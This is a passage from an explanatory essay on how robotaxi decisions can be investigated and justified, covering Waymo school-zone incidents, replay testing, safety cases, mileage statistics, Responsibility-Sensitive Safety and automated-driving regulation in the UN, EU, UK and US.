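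If this is right, the difference matters, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the comparison only evaluates the car's response, not what the network detected or why the car was travelling at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. The figures could be the same if the car had happened to brake for something other than the girl.

The verdict also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Suppose the car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph about 1.2. The driver therefore starts braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later than the car. A small change in the assumed human reaction time would change the result greatly.

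The starting speed matters even more. If the same driver has a reaction time of one second but approaches at 10 mph, and the girl appears at the same distance, the car stops about 3 metres short of her. A human driver could also have done worse. Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, noted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver at the same speed therefore does not show whether that speed was appropriate.

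Federal regulators are asking a similar question about a robotaxi's collision with a girl near a school. In *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA describes the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, draws on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. It reports that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car. The robotaxi was in a 25-mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15-mph one. NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

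A replay could help show whether the car was being cautious. Engineers could rerun the seconds before the girl appeared without the queue, the crossing guard and the other children, then check whether the car would have approached any faster. If it would still have approached at 17 mph, none of those warning signs had affected its speed. Waymo has not published how its system stores earlier information, so outsiders can't tell whether this replay would need to restore a hidden state.

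### Who can run the tests

NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of what an event recorder leaves out, in questions that appear in Waymo's formal response to the investigation. The agency wants video of the 30 seconds before contact, alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the collision. If the video doesn't make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo has to add views of the perception or planning elements that influenced it. A controller that outputs only steering and speed would produce no such predictions, so its maker would need replays to answer properly.

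The public copy of Waymo's response includes the questions but omits the answers. The regulator may be able to assess Waymo's explanation, but the girl's family and independent researchers can't do so from this document. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil actions for damages. A family that sued would need its own experts and access to the company's data.

A company can allow an independent check without publishing its network. An investigator could choose the edits, watch the company run them and compare the replayed hidden states with those recorded on the road. The company could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each software version before release, so that nobody could later substitute a different network unnoticed.

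A replay of the car's decision has to include instructions from people outside the car. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A replay without that answer might show the car waiting, and investigators would look for a fault in the wrong place.

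Waymo had already recalled its cars over similar behaviour and said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. But most of the incidents came after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Engineers can replay recordings of old incidents to check that the updated software handles them, but they can only learn from further driving whether the company found the whole cause.

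## Can a safety case justify decisions that nobody can explain?

A replay covers one decision and can take months. A regulator deciding whether thousands of cars may drive needs an argument about the whole system. Developers increasingly present this argument as a safety case. A safety case starts from a claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also contains evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

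### A safety case for a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a company claims that its recurrent planner yields to pedestrians at marked crossings in daylight on roads with a 30-mph limit. The company could support this with four narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car yields to people in view | No failures in 3,000 varied test approaches | The tests included no wheelchair users |
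| It still yields when a van has hidden someone for up to three seconds | No failures in 3,000 replays with the person masked | Busy traffic makes the memory fade sooner |
| It yields because of the person | The car no longer yields in replays with the person erased | It still yields, because of the painted stripes |
| A separate rule checker stops the car if the planner fails | The checker stops the car when engineers disable the planner's braking | Both rely on the same faulty list of objects |

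The last column lists reasons a safety argument might fail, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. Their method, Assurance 2.0, makes defeaters part of the safety case, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

The test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which for 3,000 approaches is one in 1,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 such approaches a day could therefore fail to yield ten times a day and still be consistent with the test results.

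Only the third narrower claim is about the planner's reasons, and a safety case can do without it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes instructions from its user in everyday language. They considered nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and argued that the model refuses dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. These claims are about behaviour, so the same structure would suit a recurrent network. However, the case covers driving in the CARLA simulator and doesn't support a claim about real streets.

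When a safety case leaves out the planner's reasons, it is harder to infer from the tests how the car will behave in new situations. A car that yields because of the painted stripes could pass every test at freshly painted crossings and then fail where the paint has worn away.

### What the standards ask of explanations

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, does not prescribe particular methods. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as emphasising evidence-based safety arguments that cover transparency, among other things. The University of York's AMLAS guidance divides the assurance of machine learning into six stages, from defining the system's safety role to its use in service. In *2.8 Explainability*, also published by York as guidance, Omeiza and Kunze argue that a car should be able to explain what it has seen, what it plans to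 do and what it has done. They also say that existing regulations on explanation are too general to guide carmakers.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is more demanding. It describes how a triggering condition, such as darkness, can activate a weakness in an AI component and cause an error that spreads through the system. Developers must look for such errors and weaknesses in their safety analysis.

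Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) asked in *Output Type Before Quality* which explanation methods could supply this kind of evidence. They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and two other standards, and scored six methods by the form of their output. A ranked list of inputs from SHAP fails the criterion that requires a chain of causes, however accurate the ranking, because the list doesn't show what causes what. A structural causal model, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, while the best non-causal method scored 3. For investigating incidents, the gap between them was half of the available points.

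These scores depend partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "causal" strictly, to mean what happens when someone intervenes, and acknowledge that other readings would treat the methods more equally. They also scored only the form of the output, so a diagram with arrows in the wrong places would still get full marks.

In one experiment, researchers applied seven disturbances, including darkness, fog and rain, to 1,996 real driving clips and recorded how a vision-language-action model's path changed. The fitted causal diagram connected only three of the disturbances to the path, but comparing clean and disturbed clips directly showed effects for all seven. The same comparison would work on a recurrent network if the disturbance also covered earlier frames. For a safety case, such tests are probably better evidence of causes than a diagram fitted to recordings.

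### How many miles are enough?

A company could skip the planner's reasons and point to its cars' record on the road. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(-λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

which is the same limit as for the test approaches. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to show how much driving a convincing record requires. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that figure, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Each fatal crash raises the requirement.

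| Fatal crashes | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |

Even a robotaxi fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one.

Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in 2026. Even with no fatal crashes in 200 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the national figure for human drivers. With one fatal crash, the limit would be 2.4. People can also disagree about which crashes to count, for instance when a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light. The national figure is also a poor match because it includes rural roads and motorways, while robotaxis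 drive mostly in cities.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give a clearer result sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer overall than the average human driver where they drove. But the serious-injury figure is based on few crashes, and human drivers don't report many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing.

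Such comparisons need mileage as well as crash counts. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. In comments to the agency, Consumer Reports (2026) asked it to collect the miles driven too.

Software updates create a further problem because a mileage total combines the records of many versions, and the latest may have driven very little. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that training the same kind of model on the same data can produce different results. A retrained recurrent planner may therefore lack a safe behavior that the previous version had. At five million miles a week, a fleet would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles with one version.

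Near misses provide evidence faster than crashes do. In October 2026, the European Commission told a UN working group about tests on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In those tests, the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the recordings are of human drivers, and an automated car may crash for reasons that following distance doesn't reveal.

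### Judging the action by an explicit rule

Engineers can also check each manoeuvre against a written rule while the car drives. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS gives a minimum safe distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) - v_f² / (2 b_max)

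Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. If the result is negative, d is zero. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a for a response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at up to b_max. If the gap is at least d when this begins, the cars don't collide.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

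d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

A software checker can compute the required gap many times a second and make the car brake when the actual gap is too small. The check works the same way whether the planner is a decision tree or a recurrent network with a million weights. After a crash, the company can report, for example, that the rule required 79 metres and the car had kept 85, and anyone with reliable measurements can check the calculation.

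The rule still depends on assumptions that people choose. If engineers assume the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required distance falls from 79 metres to 39. IEEE 2846, another industry standard, sets out how to state such assumptions, including what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

The checker also depends on correct perception. In the motorway example, the network registered a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead in an empty lane. For a stationary object, v_f is zero and the required distance is 135 metres, so a checker that received this false detection would make the car brake. A checker with its own lidar data would not, but it would still allow the car to brake. Under RSS, the lorry behind must leave enough room for the car ahead to brake at up to b_max, whatever the reason. The phantom stop would therefore comply with RSS even though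 it would be bad driving.

A checker that receives only the objects now in view has no record of a child who has just walked behind a van. RSS therefore requires cars to allow for people who might emerge from hidden places, which means slowing down near many vans that have nobody behind them. If the checker instead receives remembered objects from a recurrent perception network, its result depends on a hidden state that nobody can interpret.

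### What the law requires in late 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved the most important new rules, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which binds the countries that apply it, and a parallel global technical regulation, which each country can choose to adopt. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

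Both texts centre on a safety case. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service and report significant safety events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British government proposed in May 2026 that the accompanying guidance ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the human-driver standard. Without that explanation, two companies could meet the standard using very different assumptions about how a competent and careful driver behaves.

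The January draft of the technical regulation includes some rules for individual manoeuvres. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes one that requires the system to "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it can't avoid. The Tempe investigation criticised Uber's choice not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. That choice would conflict with this rule, and showing this wouldn't require examining the inside of a network. The draft also requires cars to store safety-related data and manufacturers to supply information for interpreting it. This information is simple to supply for an event such as a request to take over, but for a hidden state a manufacturer could supply the means of replay and not a list of what the numbers mean.

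In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after accidents.

The EU's approval rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and amended several times up to March 2026, require manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The original text defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Read literally, this definition allows automation to make some people less safe. If automation reduced deaths among occupants from eight to three but raised deaths among cyclists from two to four, total deaths would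 fall from ten to seven and the overall risk would be lower.

The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to these type-approval rules. It requires the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight, when writing future vehicle rules. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) describes people's rights to an explanation of some automated decisions under the Act and under European and British data protection law. Lawmakers wrote these rights with decisions such as loan refusals in mind, and a pedestrian probably could not use them to demand the reasons for an emergency manoeuvre.

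The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. Secondary legislation still has to supply much of the detail, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. During the legal review that preceded the Act, the National Physical Laboratory recommended that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that cars store key data from before, during and after an accident.

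The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the general safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. In July 2026 it began consulting on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, with comments open for a year. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review.

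| Jurisdiction | Duty to show overall safety | Duty concerning a single event |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Safety case, audits and monitoring | Store data, investigate and report |
| European Union | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Report in-service data to authorities |
| United Kingdom | As safe as careful and competent drivers | Cooperate with inspectors |
| United States | Self-certification under general vehicle standards | Report certain crashes and answer NHTSA's questions |

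NHTSA came closest to demanding the reasons behind a single decision when it asked Waymo about the decision-making that led to the Santa Monica collision. But Waymo's duty to answer arose from an investigation and is owed to the regulator. Like the other duties in the last column, it does not entitle the injured person to an explanation.

### Does a good record answer the person who was hurt?

If robotaxis injure 20 people in a city in a year, and human drivers would have injured 100, the city has a strong reason to allow the robotaxis. Similarly, the drug trials that Babic and colleagues discuss are a reason to allow a drug.

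One of the 20 people injured is a passenger whose car braked for a phantom vehicle and was hit by a lorry. The company can tell her that she was less likely to be injured in its car than in an ordinary taxi. That justifies having exposed her to the risk, but it doesn't justify the braking, because a car that didn't brake for phantom vehicles would have spared the other 80 people just as well. She may also not be one of the 100 people whom human drivers would have hurt, so the company can't tell her that she would have been injured anyway.

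Sanchi (2026), in *AI & Society*, defends explainability as a legal requirement. A lawyer could argue for such a requirement from the passenger's position. To win a claim that the car was defective, the passenger may have to show what went wrong, but the company has the network, the recording and the expertise. A duty to explain would shift that burden to the company, which is able to meet it. It would also let a court distinguish a freak event from a fault that the company had already seen in other cars. Omeiza and Kunze similarly treat accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards and to hold someone responsible if it didn't.

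The strongest reply is that such a requirement could lead to deaths. Suppose the best planner people can read would injure 40 people a year in the same city, while the unreadable one injures 20. If the unreadable planner were banned, 20 more people would be injured each year, and they have as good a claim to protection as the passenger. An explanation would not undo her injury, and she could be compensated under strict liability without an explanation. Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be worse, but nobody has shown this for systems that work from camera images.

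This reply succeeds against a law that allows only readable networks on the road, but it has little force against one that requires companies to keep the exact software, record the inputs and hidden states, and rerun the decision after someone is seriously hurt. Those duties don't change how the car drives, so they can't make it less safe. They would usually let investigators establish whether the car would have braked without the phantom and whether the same fault appears in recordings from other cars, though they might not find a complete explanation.

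The EU is moving towards this arrangement through liability law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company can still sell cars that use a network nobody can interpret, but these rules give it a financial reason to be able to explain what happened.

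Lawyers and engineers have not yet agreed on what such an account should contain. In *Explanations for Lawyers*, Dennis and Schwammberger present a plan to find out which explanations help in litigation over autonomous systems. In many cases, the network's reasons may matter little. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, the video and the traffic code are enough to show that it acted wrongly. If it keeps a safe distance, obeys every rule and hits a person who falls from a bridge, the same kind of evidence may be enough to justify what it did. The reasons matter most in cases like the phantom braking, where the rule checker finds no violation, the fleet's record is good, and the passenger still wants to know why her car stopped.
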